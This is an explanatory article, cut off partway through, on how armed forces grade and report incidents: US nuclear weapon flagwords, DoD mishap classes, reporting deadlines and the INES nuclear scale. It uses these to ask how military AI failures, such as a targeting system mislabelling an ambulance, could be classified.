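# Severity-Graded Incident Classification for AI Failures in Defense

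## What an incident code does

An incident code is a set of defined event categories, each with its own reporting duty and disclosure rule. Armed forces write these codes in advance so that, when something goes wrong, people already know whom to tell, how quickly, and how much the public may hear. The best-known codes cover US nuclear weapons. Urgent reports under these codes open with a flagword, a code name such as Broken Arrow that identifies the report's category. No comparable grading exists for military AI failures, though bills before the US Congress in 2026 would create reporting programs for them.

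Most of the basic terms come from ordinary safety work, and one invented case can explain them. An army uses software to identify military vehicles in drone footage, and the software labels an ambulance a missile launcher. How serious the error is depends on what happens next.

### Hazard, near miss and accident

If engineers find the error in testing, nobody is in danger yet. The mislabelling is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. It still matters to every unit that has the software because it is a shared fault, a defect present in every copy.

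Now suppose the testers missed it, and the false label appears on an operator's screen during a real mission. The operator zooms in, sees a red cross and rejects the target. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. A safeguard is any device, procedure or human check meant to keep a fault from causing harm. Here it was the operator's second look. If the operator had approved the target and the missile had landed in an empty field, that would also be a near miss, but a more worrying one, because no safeguard worked.

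In the worst version, the operator accepts the label, the crew fires and the people in the ambulance die. That is an accident, which the US military usually calls a mishap, meaning an unplanned event, other than enemy action, that causes injury, death or damage. The term fits this case badly because the crew intended to fire, and the only unplanned thing was what they hit.

Armed forces define "accident", "incident" and "mishap" differently. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 375 Chapter 16*, an accident is an event that injures or kills someone or makes them ill, while an incident damages property or equipment. A strike on an ambulance would therefore be an accident if the crew were aboard, but an incident if it were parked and empty. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Mishap Reporting*, a US Navy guidance page, uses "mishap" for both. In the phrase "incident code", "incident" has a broader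 meaning that includes hazards and near misses. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 5100.29C Volume 9* classifies near misses as hazards, so a tally of hazards would combine flaws found on a test bench with cases in which an operator saved an ambulance at the last second.

Civilian AI has the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the OECD and EU AI Act definitions cover only harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm, so it would count the ambulance that the operator spared, while the other two would not.

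### The four parts of a code

The first part of an incident code defines the categories of event that a report can concern. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), the Pentagon's general rulebook for accidents, sorts mishaps into aviation, weapons, space, motor vehicle, ground and afloat, with no category for software. If a drone fired the missile at the ambulance, an officer could justify filing the strike under aviation or weapons, and in either case the mislabelling that caused it would be only a detail in the file.

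An incident code also sets thresholds, the conditions an event must meet to fall into a category or level. Many codes use a series of thresholds to define severity levels, which rank how serious an event was or could have been. Some thresholds are sums of money. In a 2014 U.S. Marine Corps table, a mishap was Class D if it caused $20,000 to $49,999 in damage or certain minor injuries. The table also required a hazard report for any near miss or identified hazard, with no minimum cost. This exception matters in the ambulance case because a mislabelling that the operator catches costs nothing, so a scale based only on repair costs would exclude it.

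Other thresholds depend on who would want to know. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026) has a tier for events of national-level interest, which commanders report under the flagword PINNACLE to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's current title). Events that matter urgently to the service but not to the nation go to the Air Force's own civilian and military leaders as BEELINE reports. A third kind of report goes to the same leaders for events that do not require immediate notice. The price of a wrecked vehicle has little effect on the tier, so a burning ambulance shown on the evening news would be of national interest whatever the ambulance cost.

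The third part sets a reporting clock, the time allowed between discovering an event and reporting it, and names the recipient. Military clocks can be very short. According to Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting*, an unofficial digest of Marine Corps rules, units have 15 minutes from awareness to get a PINNACLE report to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 3504.2A* sets a 20-minute standard for the exercises that measure how quickly such reports arrive. Air Force commanders may not delay a report to gather more facts or check whether another unit is already sending one, and watch officers may not delay it over grammar. By comparison, a Senate bill described by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, would give AI contractors 72 hours to report a national security incident such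 as the theft of a model.

All these reporting periods start when somebody notices the incident, which could take a while in the ambulance case. The crew believes it has destroyed a missile launcher, so the 15 minutes don't begin until someone looks at the wreck or a hospital complains.

The last part is the disclosure rule, which sets who may learn what. Every report in the Air Force's alert system starts out as at least "controlled unclassified information", a marking for material that is not secret but is still restricted, and the officer who writes the report decides whether it needs a higher marking. The Pentagon's rulebook covers what happens afterwards in much more detail, with separate provisions for requests from Congress, contractors, foreign militaries' safety agencies and other US agencies, and for keeping safety evidence out of court. The services must have policies for notifying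 a dead service member's family when an investigation opens. If an on-duty mishap kills a civilian employee of the department, a Pentagon official must notify the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the civilian workplace regulator.

### Purposes that conflict

An incident code has at least four uses, and a report that is good for one is often bad for another. Commanders want a quick alert. Engineers and safety officers want to learn the cause so they can prevent the failure from happening again. Lawyers and superiors want to establish who was responsible, and the public wants to know what its armed forces have done.

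The tension between speed and understanding is the easiest to see. Fifteen minutes after the strike, the best available report might be "possible civilian vehicle hit", and it could well be wrong. The Air Force accepts this. Its rules state that an urgent report is no substitute for an accident investigation, so it issues the alert and the explanation separately.

Blame is a harder problem because, in the near-miss version, the operator may be the only person who knows that the software made a mistake. If filing a report means a superior will ask why the operator hovered over the approve button for ten seconds, the operator has good reason to say nothing. Automated monitoring catches only some of the incidents that operators don't report. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in commercial generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3%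 of the incidents. Those were office systems with good logging, and monitoring is unlikely to do better with software running on a drone feed in a war zone.

The US military addresses this by running two investigations. A safety investigation looks for the cause, and a separate legal investigation collects evidence that a court or a commander can use. Investigators can promise confidentiality to witnesses in the safety investigation, backed by safety privilege, the rule that evidence given to that investigation may not be used to punish the witness. The Department of Defense prescribes both kinds of investigation for friendly fire, which is probably the closest existing parallel to the ambulance case. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it means that the most candid account of what happened goes to the fewest readers, who are unlikely to include a bereaved family.

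Learning and alerting also require different numbers of reports. Someone studying the software would want a report of every false label, including the trivial ones, but a watch officer who received them all would soon stop reading. Near-miss systems avoid this problem by staying separate from urgent channels, and they tend to develop around one kind of event. When CNA (2025), a US research organisation, studied near-miss reporting in the military services, its interviewees included people who knew the systems for bird strikes and airdrop malfunctions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted near-miss system exists for AI in any sector.

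Disclosing a fault can also help the enemy. If the army announces that its software confuses ambulances with launchers, the other side learns how to hide a launcher. If the army keeps quiet, the flaw may also stay hidden from an ally that bought the same product, or from units elsewhere that are using it that night. Nuclear accidents raised the same kind of dilemma, but a shared software fault is in every copy, not in one place like a bomb that falls out of an aircraft.

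Militaries therefore mostly don't use one document for all four purposes. They use an urgent report for alerting, a privileged report for learning and a legal report for establishing responsibility, and they release to the public whatever the disclosure rules allow.

### Where armed forces use AI now

The ambulance example is invented, but software that speeds up targeting is in daily use. The largest known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and sensor data for commanders and shortens the steps between finding a target and striking it. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends targets, plans or actions to a person who decides. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Terrill (2026)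 reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. Stanley did not say how many of those targets software had identified. If it had identified all of them and been wrong one time in a thousand (an illustrative rate), 13 of the strikes would have hit the wrong thing.

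Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles also rely on software to navigate and, in some cases, to track targets. Most leave the decision to fire to a person. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The older codes do at least address drones, since the Pentagon's rulebook refers to a NATO agreement on investigating accidents that covers both crewed and uncrewed military aircraft.

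Language models are the newest kind of AI in defense and have spread the fastest. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It began with Google's Gemini, and the department added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost every day, according to an official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. These counts deserve some caution, because a day later the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure larger than that all-time total. Quality is even harder to judge, because as of June the Pentagon had published no error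 rates for the platform, according to TNW's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

A mistake in a logistics memo is far less serious than a strike on an ambulance, but the same families of models are moving onto more sensitive networks. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

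Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was already using on classified systems, was not on the list. The company had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department wanted them available for "all lawful purposes". By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers, and Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok instead, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Because the model inside Maven changed within months while the product kept its name, an incident report that attributes a false label to "Maven" does not identify which model produced it.

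It is also unclear, at least from outside, who would receive such a report. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office that runs Maven the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order required agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The office's new website lists two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven when asked (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

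## The code words for US nuclear weapon accidents

An Air Force commander whose unit has an accident with a nuclear weapon knows which command center to alert and has minutes to do it. By contrast, it may be unclear who would receive a report about a false label in Maven.

Six flagwords cover most nuclear accidents and incidents: Nucflash, Broken Arrow, Empty Quiver, Bent Spear, Faded Giant and Dull Sword. The most detailed current definitions are in the Department of the Air Force's manual for weapons accident investigators, *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024). Other official documents define some of these words differently, and some of the definitions contradict each other.

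### What each flagword covers

Nucflash ranks highest. It is for accidental, unauthorized or unexplained events that could create a risk of war, and three kinds of event qualify:

- an actual or possible nuclear detonation by US forces, or by allied forces that the United States supports
- the accidental or unauthorized launch of a missile that carries a nuclear warhead or could carry one
- an unauthorized flight, or a departure from an approved flight plan, by an aircraft that carries nuclear weapons or could carry them, if someone might perceive it as a hostile act

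Broken Arrow is the code word for accidents that could not create a risk of war. The familiar count of 32 US nuclear weapon accidents is a count of Broken Arrows. The category covers the accidental or unauthorized firing of a nuclear-capable weapon system, a nuclear detonation, and a weapon or nuclear component that burns or explodes without a nuclear yield. It also covers plutonium or uranium contamination, the jettisoning of a weapon or nuclear component, and any public hazard, "actual or perceived".

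An accidental nuclear explosion can be either a Broken Arrow or a Nucflash. A warhead that exploded in a storage bunker in the middle of the United States might kill thousands of people and still be a Broken Arrow, if no other government was likely to mistake it for an attack. Choosing between the two categories therefore means guessing, within minutes, how the event looks from abroad.

Empty Quiver is the loss, theft or seizure of a nuclear weapon. An attempted theft is only a Bent Spear. Empty Quiver seems to overlap with Broken Arrow. If a crew drops a bomb into the sea to save its aircraft, the incident is a Broken Arrow, and if searchers then fail to find the bomb, it would also seem to be an Empty Quiver.

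Bent Spear covers mishaps that fall short of an accident. A typical case is damage so severe that the weapon needs major rework, replacement or recertification by the Department of Energy. Others are an attempted theft, a sign that someone has armed a weapon without proper authorization, and damage to an aircraft or other carrier that could lead to the loss of its weapon. A broad clause also covers events that could lead to an accident and that any of several offices, including the Pentagon's public affairs office, would want to know about.

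The flagword for radioactive contamination can depend on which part of the weapon it came from. Contamination from plutonium or uranium is a Broken Arrow. Contamination from a part that technicians replace periodically, such as a neutron generator or a gas reservoir, is a Bent Spear. A malfunction that leads only to a suspected release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, is a Dull Sword.

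Faded Giant is for radiological accidents and is the only one of the six code words with numerical thresholds. It has two grades, based on radiation dose measured in rem. A PINNACLE Faded Giant covers doses of at least 25 rem to the whole body, 75 to an eye or 250 to a hand or other extremity. For a BEELINE Faded Giant, the thresholds are 5, 15 and 50 rem. A release also counts if a person standing there for 24 hours could have received 25 rem, so the Air Force can grade a leak in an empty building by the dose it could have caused. News coverage can also put an event in either grade, whatever the dose.

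Dull Sword covers any other event that weakens, or could weaken, "nuclear surety", the military's term for the combined safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons. Most Dull Swords involve faulty equipment or broken rules.

### How the alert reaches Washington

The alert is sent as an OPREP-3, an operational report used across the armed services. Reports of events of national-level interest carry the prefix PINNACLE and go to the National Military Command Center. The U.S. Air Force's 2018 reporting manual gives this prefix to Nucflash, Broken Arrow and Empty Quiver. The prefix also applies to Emergency Evacuation and Emergency Disablement, which are used when US forces are moving nuclear weapons out of danger or making them unusable. Those are deliberate acts, so a PINNACLE report doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake.

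In July 2026, the Department of the Air Force replaced the 2018 manual with an instruction that sets the current procedure. The first wing or installation commander to learn of an event is responsible for reporting it, and command post staff normally send the report. For a PINNACLE event, they type the alert into the command center's chat room on the military's secret-level network, then immediately telephone the Joint Staff's operations directorate. The written report follows through a military message system and classified email. If the alert contains Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, the staff may not use the chat room and must give the first report over a secure voice line.

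| Report | First alert | Written report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PINNACLE Nucflash | 5 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| Other PINNACLE reports | 15 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| BEELINE | 30 minutes from the incident | 1 hour after headquarters acknowledges the alert |
| Commander's critical information (not urgent enough for BEELINE) | 30 minutes from the incident | 4 hours after headquarters acknowledges the alert |

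The instruction presents these times as goals. Taken literally, they also run from the incident, so a unit could miss the deadline before it knew that anything had happened. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013), which applies to all the services, also calls for a voice report within 15 minutes "of occurrence" and a written one within an hour. The Marine Corps rules in the Semper Admin Portal digest instead count from when the unit learns of the incident, so it can always comply.

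The table has no separate row for Bent Spear, so its deadline presumably depends on whether the commander also considers the event to be of national interest. Under the 2018 manual, command posts had to upgrade a BEELINE report to PINNACLE if the event led to a higher level of military action, attracted national-level interest, affected international relations or national policy, or caused immediate widespread news coverage. News coverage could therefore change a report's category even if the weapon's condition stayed the same.

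To upgrade a report, staff now send a new initial report at the higher level, which automatically closes the old one. The new report carries the time the new information arrived rather than the time of the event. This is fair to the staff, who cannot report what they don't know, but it makes a slow discovery harder to see in the record.

*U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, a web page, reproduces older wording and sample Navy messages dated 1992 and 1993. It lists up to 12 items for a Broken Arrow report, including casualties, radiation readings, the condition of the weapon, news releases and the "public and political implications". The older format also asked for the cause of the accident. By 2018 the Air Force had told its command posts to leave out witness quotations and speculation about causes, responsibility or equipment failure, which avoids prejudging the later investigations.

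Once the alert arrives, the command center starts a conference call that may include the White House Situation Room, the Department of Energy and the FBI. A senior Joint Staff officer chooses which regional command will take charge and has a nearby base send the first response force. The Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010) also requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to notify the defense secretary and the White House immediately, partly so that the United States can meet its duties under a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union.

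The same instruction requires everyone to treat a nuclear weapon incident as a hostile act until proven otherwise, yet a flagword like Broken Arrow means an accident. The sender has to choose the flagword before the FBI has investigated, so the first label is provisional.

A separate safety report follows through different channels. Investigators must send a preliminary message within 24 hours for every flagword except Dull Sword, which allows five days. They need the agreement of the Air Force Safety Center's weapons division to lower the flagword later, but not to raise it. The manual advises raising it only when the event needs a time-critical response.

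Secret programs have their own version of the OPREP-3, called Crescent Edge. The caller gives contact details and uses PINNACLE or BEELINE to indicate how senior the recipient should be. The caller is not allowed to name the program or describe what happened.

### Where the definitions disagree

The clearest contradiction is in the glossary of the Pentagon's 2013 manual, which defines Broken Arrow twice, under "nuclear weapon accident" and under the name of the report. The accident entry includes a launch that "could create the risk of an outbreak of war", but the report entry covers only accidents that create no risk of nuclear war. An officer who looked up the accident entry could send a Broken Arrow for an event that the Air Force manual classifies as a Nucflash, and the deadlines for the two reports differ by ten minutes.

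The classification of theft has a similar problem. The 2013 glossary lists the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon under Empty Quiver but also includes all three events in the Broken Arrow report. Damage from bad weather or another "unfavorable environment" appears under both Broken Arrow and Bent Spear. Even the meaning of "incident" varies. The 2010 instruction uses it as the general term for both accidents and hostile acts. The body of the 2024 Air Force manual uses it for the level below an accident, while the manual's glossary defines it as an intentional act involving suspected criminals or terrorists.

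Some of these differences come from revisions. In the older wording with the Navy examples, a flight was a Nucflash if the aircraft strayed from its plan and had "the capability to penetrate the airspace of another nuclear-capable country". Most long-range bombers have that capability wherever they are. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (1993) used a narrower test, whether others could perceive the flight as a hostile act, and the 2024 manual keeps it. The Air Force's 2018 operational reporting manual still had the older test, so for several years the service's safety staff and command posts used different definitions of its most urgent flagword.

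The older definition of Nucflash also included unidentified objects on a missile warning system, or interference with the system, if these seemed threatening enough to risk nuclear war. The 2018 manual extended this to missile launches, objects re-entering from space and hostile damage to US military satellites. The 2024 safety manual omits these events because it covers only accidents to American and allied weapons. A command post could therefore classify a false alarm on a radar screen as a Nucflash when a safety investigator would not.

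Other flagwords changed in smaller ways. Bent Spear once applied if anything raised a suspicion that a weapon was partially or fully armed. It now applies if an event indicates that someone armed a weapon without proper authorization, which seems like a higher bar. Faded Giant once included damage to a reactor core and defined a harmful release in words such as "hazard to life, health, or property". The Air Force has since replaced most of those words with radiation doses. Empty Quiver does not appear in the 1993 directive's list of terms.

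These discrepancies may cause little trouble on the day of an accident, because officers will alert the command center whichever word they choose. They matter more to anyone who counts events afterwards. A Bent Spear from 1992 and one from 2024 met different tests, so a rise or fall in the count could reflect edits to the definition.

### How far the flagwords measure severity

The 2024 manual lists its main flagwords from most to least severe: Nucflash, Broken Arrow, Empty Quiver, Bent Spear. The order is strange if severity means the harm an event could cause, because a stolen warhead (Empty Quiver), which thieves might use, ranks below one that a crew has jettisoned (Broken Arrow). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008) described Empty Quiver as the most worrisome.

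The ranking makes more sense as a measure of how quickly the president and the defense secretary need to know. In the older wording's sample Nucflash message, an F-106 fighter carrying a nuclear warhead crashes into the sea near a Russian battle group, and the unit reports it four minutes later. The same crash in an empty stretch of ocean would be a Broken Arrow at most. The crash near the battle group belongs in the top category because the Russians could mistake it for an attack.

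The sample Broken Arrow message describes a truck fire at Pearl Harbor that kills two people and injures three. The Trident missile on the truck neither explodes nor burns, and the sender reports no radiation hazard. Under today's Air Force definitions, the accident could arguably be a Broken Arrow if people nearby perceived a public hazard, a Bent Spear if the scorched missile needed recertifying, or a Dull Sword if the fire merely exposed the weapon to an abnormal environment. The deaths don't determine the label, because casualties aren't a criterion in any of these definitions.

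If a nuclear event injures someone or causes damage, the Air Force gives it a flagword for the kind of event and a mishap class, from A to E, for the casualties and repair costs. This second scale is fairly strong evidence that the flagwords alone were not enough to measure damage.

Several thresholds also depend more on public attention than on danger. A perceived public hazard is enough for a Broken Arrow, and the prospect of an adverse public reaction is enough for a Bent Spear. This is reasonable in an alert system, because the defense secretary should hear about a nuclear weapon incident from the Air Force before hearing about it from a journalist. But two identical faults can receive different flagwords because one happened near a town.

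Faded Giant is the exception because radiation can be measured in a single unit. A dose of 25 rem is worse than a dose of 5, and anyone with the readings can check which grade applies. No comparable unit exists for a stolen bomb or an unauthorized flight.

### Dull Sword and faulty equipment

Dull Sword, the least urgent category, covers a very wide range of events. Its triggers include a tow vehicle with bad brakes, a crane with a failed limit switch, lightning near a weapon and a major failure of an intrusion alarm. The manual excludes flat tires, dents and nuisance alarms. It also excludes a momentary lapse in following the rule that two people must be present, as long as nobody had the chance to tamper with a critical part or remove codes undetected.

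Some of the triggers are much more alarming. If a fault in the command and control system produces a signal that a weapon is arming or launching, the event is a Dull Sword, the same category as the brakes, whether the signal is false or real. It could be a Bent Spear if the signal indicated that someone had armed the weapon without authorization. Using uncertified software on a nuclear weapon system is also a Dull Sword, and this is one of the few places where the definitions mention software.

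Most Dull Swords involve no warhead. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified government files, has eight pages from the 1981 history of the 320th Bombardment Wing and a 101-page file on Dull Swords involving the F-16 fighter. One type of aircraft can generate that many records because the category includes vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons, even when they have none on board.

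Under the current criteria, it is a Dull Sword if an F-16 certified for nuclear missions accidentally drops a practice bomb from a mounting point that could hold a nuclear one. This applies even if nobody is hurt and the bomb lands in an empty field, because the same fault might one day release a real weapon. Damage to the equipment that lets the crew monitor and arm a nuclear weapon is also a Dull Sword if it could affect the aircraft's certification. The two events receive the same flagword, although in ordinary safety terms the damaged equipment is a hazard and the dropped bomb is close to a near miss.

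The reports start with mechanics and supervisors. At Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas, each unit with nuclear-certified equipment has a monitor who records malfunctions on a local form, the "DULL SWORD Worksheet", and must send it to the wing's safety office within three duty days. Units have five calendar days from notification to enter a preliminary message in the Air Force's safety database, and 30 days to enter the final one. Classified reports are sent separately, and the unclassified database holds only a placeholder number for them.

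The Safety Center reads the reports for patterns and posts a summary every quarter, so that bases can learn from problems elsewhere, such as a broken crane. It forbids anyone to publish comparisons between units based on the reports, because the criteria are so broad that the numbers could be misleading. A unit with many Dull Swords might have bad equipment or just a conscientious monitor.

### The Minot flight

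In a Bent Spear incident in the summer of 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The crew flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the missiles sat on the ramp for nine hours before anyone noticed the mistake.

The flight wasn't a Broken Arrow, because nothing burned, exploded or leaked, and the crew jettisoned nothing. Whether it was a Nucflash is less clear. Under the Air Force's 1993 wording, the flight would have had to look like a hostile act, and a bomber flying from North Dakota to Louisiana threatens nobody. The older wording applied to any unauthorized flight by a nuclear-armed aircraft that could reach another nuclear power, as a B-52 can. The answer would then depend on whether permission to fly the aircraft covered weapons that nobody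 knew were on it.

Empty Quiver arguably fits too. For hours, the people responsible for six nuclear weapons did not know where the weapons were, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "lost". But the missiles were always on an Air Force aircraft or base, and no outsider took them. The definitions don't specify how long a weapon must be missing, or whether it counts as missing if nobody is looking for it.

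That leaves Bent Spear, which the event fits mostly through the general clauses. It called for immediate action to restore nuclear surety and was bound to cause a public reaction. None of the current Bent Spear criteria specifically describes moving a weapon by mistake. The 2024 manual's glossary mentions "unauthorized movement", but only as an intentional act.

An officer in Washington would have learned from the flagword that something serious had happened to a nuclear weapon, and that it was neither an accident nor likely to cause a war. This was accurate and useful, but the same word could have meant one damaged warhead awaiting recertification or an odd reading on a test assembly. The officer would not have learned from it that six weapons were involved, that they had crossed the country, or that nobody had noticed they were missing.

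It also did not show how many checks had failed. Lt. Gen. Richard Newton, who presented the Air Force's initial findings, blamed complacency and an "unprecedented stream of procedural failures". The public heard this only because the Air Force made a one-time exception to its policy of not discussing nuclear weapons at any specific location.

The 15-minute reporting deadline did not help either. If counted from the loading mistake, it would have passed long before anyone at Barksdale looked closely at the missiles, and if counted from awareness, it could not start until someone did. The incident would have ranked low or not at all in the mishap classes, because the missiles were undamaged. If the bomber had crashed on the way, exactly the same mistakes at Minot would have been reported under the flagword Broken Arrow, and the first firefighters would probably not have known that there were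 warheads in the wreckage.

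## Measuring severity by damage done and by safeguards lost

The mishap classes measure only the harm done, so they would barely have registered the Minot flight. Civilian nuclear regulators use a scale that also counts failed safeguards, so an event can rank as serious even if it injures nobody and nothing leaks. Anyone who writes a code for military AI has to decide how much weight to give each measure, because the two can produce opposite ratings for the same event, as the example of a cheap drone shows.

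### What the mishap classes count

Under the Department of Defense's accident rulebook, a mishap's worst single outcome decides its class. The classifying officer works down a chart of questions, starting with whether anyone died, and stops at the first yes. The Naval Safety Command publishes the limits below, which have applied since October 2019.

| Class | Damage | Injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
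| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients |
| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury that costs working time after the day it happened |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Other recordable injury, such as one that needs more than first aid |
| E | Under $25,000 | Anything less |

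The rulebook defines classes down to Class D and leaves anything lower to each service. It counts damage to both private and government property, plus the cost of any environmental cleanup. It also covers off-duty military personnel, so a sergeant's fatal motorcycle crash while off duty is a Class A mishap.

Class A is the highest class, so it covers both an engine fire that costs $3 million and injures nobody and a crash that kills fifty people.

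The dollar limits have also changed, once through a Department of Defense memo, *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009), and again in 2019. The rulebook, last amended four months before the 2019 change, still lists the older figures of $2 million, $500,000, $50,000 and $20,000. An accident that cost $2.2 million was a Class A on 30 September 2019 but would have been a Class B the next day. Anyone comparing Class A totals across those years therefore needs the cost of each accident.

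A mishap's class determines which duties follow. Classes A, B and C require a safety investigation, as do work-related Class D injuries. The program office responsible for a system must also analyze the contributing hazards and recommend fixes, but only if the mishap is Class A or B and related to the system itself. For a software fault, this is probably the most valuable duty, since the program office is the body that can get every copy changed.

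### What the classes leave out

Before using the chart, the officer must decide whether the event caused any death, injury, illness or damage, and whether somebody intended the outcome. If the event did no harm, or if somebody intended the outcome, it isn't a mishap and isn't graded on the chart. The rulebook suggests that the service consider treating such an event as a near miss under its own rules.

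Twenty-one exemptions follow. The broadest covers damage or injury from direct enemy action and extends to maneuvers a crew makes in response to hostile fire or "a perceived hostile threat". If AI software falsely warns a pilot of an incoming missile and the pilot dives into a hillside, an officer could argue that the crash is exempt because the pilot was maneuvering against a perceived threat. Suspected friendly fire is not exempt.

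Another exemption covers intentional or expected damage during authorized tests and combat training. This is reasonable, because otherwise every missile that hit its target on a test range would count as a mishap. But new drones often crash in testing, and a unit that expects to lose a few may not distinguish a crash with a new cause from the ones it expected. Sabotage and other crimes are also exempt, as are accidents to contractors' employees whom the department does not directly supervise. The most serious nuclear weapons accidents are exempt too, and are covered by the flagwords instead.

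### A cheap drone with a dangerous fault

The department sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds, Group 2 up to 55, and Group 3 up to 1,320. The total loss of a crewed aircraft is always a Class A mishap, but the rulebook excludes drones in Groups 1 to 3 from that rule, so losing a small quadcopter is not automatically put in the same class as losing a fighter jet.

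The rulebook is inconsistent about the heavier drones. Its definition of Class A includes the destruction of a Group 4 or 5 drone, but its glossary entry on drone mishaps requires any drone to meet the cost or injury threshold first. This probably matters little in practice, because most drones of that size cost far more than the $2.5 million threshold.

Measuring severity by damage done works poorly for cheap systems, as an invented example shows. An army unit has a $5,000 Group 1 drone with software that follows a vehicle the operator picks. If the drone loses its radio link, the software should bring it home, but a faulty update makes it lock on to the nearest moving vehicle instead. During an exercise, the link drops while the drone is carrying a dummy warhead. The drone leaves the training range and chases a family's car down a public road until the drone hits a tree and breaks up.

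Nobody was killed or injured, so the class depends on the cost of the damage, which is $5,000. The drone is a total loss, but it belongs to Group 1, so the aircraft rule doesn't apply. A single mishap would have to destroy 500 of these drones to reach Class A on cost, 120 for Class B, 12 for Class C and five for Class D. The crash is therefore Class E, which also covers minor damage such as dented truck doors.

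Suppose the army has 2,000 of these drones, all with the update. The fault is shared, so any of them could do the same thing the next time it loses its link, which is a common event for a small drone. If they crash one at a time, the record will contain only a long series of Class E mishaps. With a live warhead and no tree, the same software behavior could have killed the family in the first crash, making it a Class A mishap.

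A few other rules might cover the event. If the warhead had been live, the unit would have had to notify the department's Explosives Safety Board even if nothing exploded. A mishap likely to attract high public interest requires a legal investigation, and a drone chasing a family car might well qualify. Read literally, the rulebook also requires one whenever an aircraft is lost, and its glossary counts drones as aircraft, but units probably don't convene one for every $5,000 quadcopter. None of these rules requires the program office to look for the bad update, although a sensible commander could ask it to.

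Small drones are also becoming harder to count. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has reclassified Groups 1 and 2 as consumables, on the grounds that they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes", according to Flying's *Hegseth Orders Pentagon Drone Surge*. The change was meant to speed up buying, but it also effectively removes these drones from the older tracking systems. It does not alter the mishap classes, but a unit that records a lost drone as spent ammunition has less reason to investigate why it crashed. The Army requested $726 million for small drones in its 2026 budget proposal, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?*, enough to buy about 145,000 at the price in the example.

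### How INES ranks nuclear events

Civilian nuclear power had a similar problem. Most events at reactors involve a failed part or a skipped procedure and harm nobody, so a scale based only on harm would rate nearly all of them zero.

In 1990, experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), drawing on similar scales in France and Japan. According to the IAEA, almost 80 countries now have an official responsible for INES. The detailed rules are in the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009).

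Level 0 events have no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents (anomaly, incident and serious incident), and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. A single death from radiation is a Level 4. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was a Level 5, and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Level 7.

The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, which would make a Level 7 a million times as severe as a Level 1. For large releases of radioactive material, the steps are roughly tenfold, with thresholds rising from tens of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) at Level 4 to tens of thousands at Level 7. The lower levels have no common unit, so the tenfold increase is more of an aspiration there.

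Raters assess an event against three criteria, and the highest result becomes the rating:

- **People and the environment.** For smaller events, the rating depends on the doses that people received and on how many people received them. From Level 4 up, raters can use the amount of material released, because a fast evacuation can keep doses low after a terrible accident. They convert every substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, a choice the manual calls "somewhat arbitrary".
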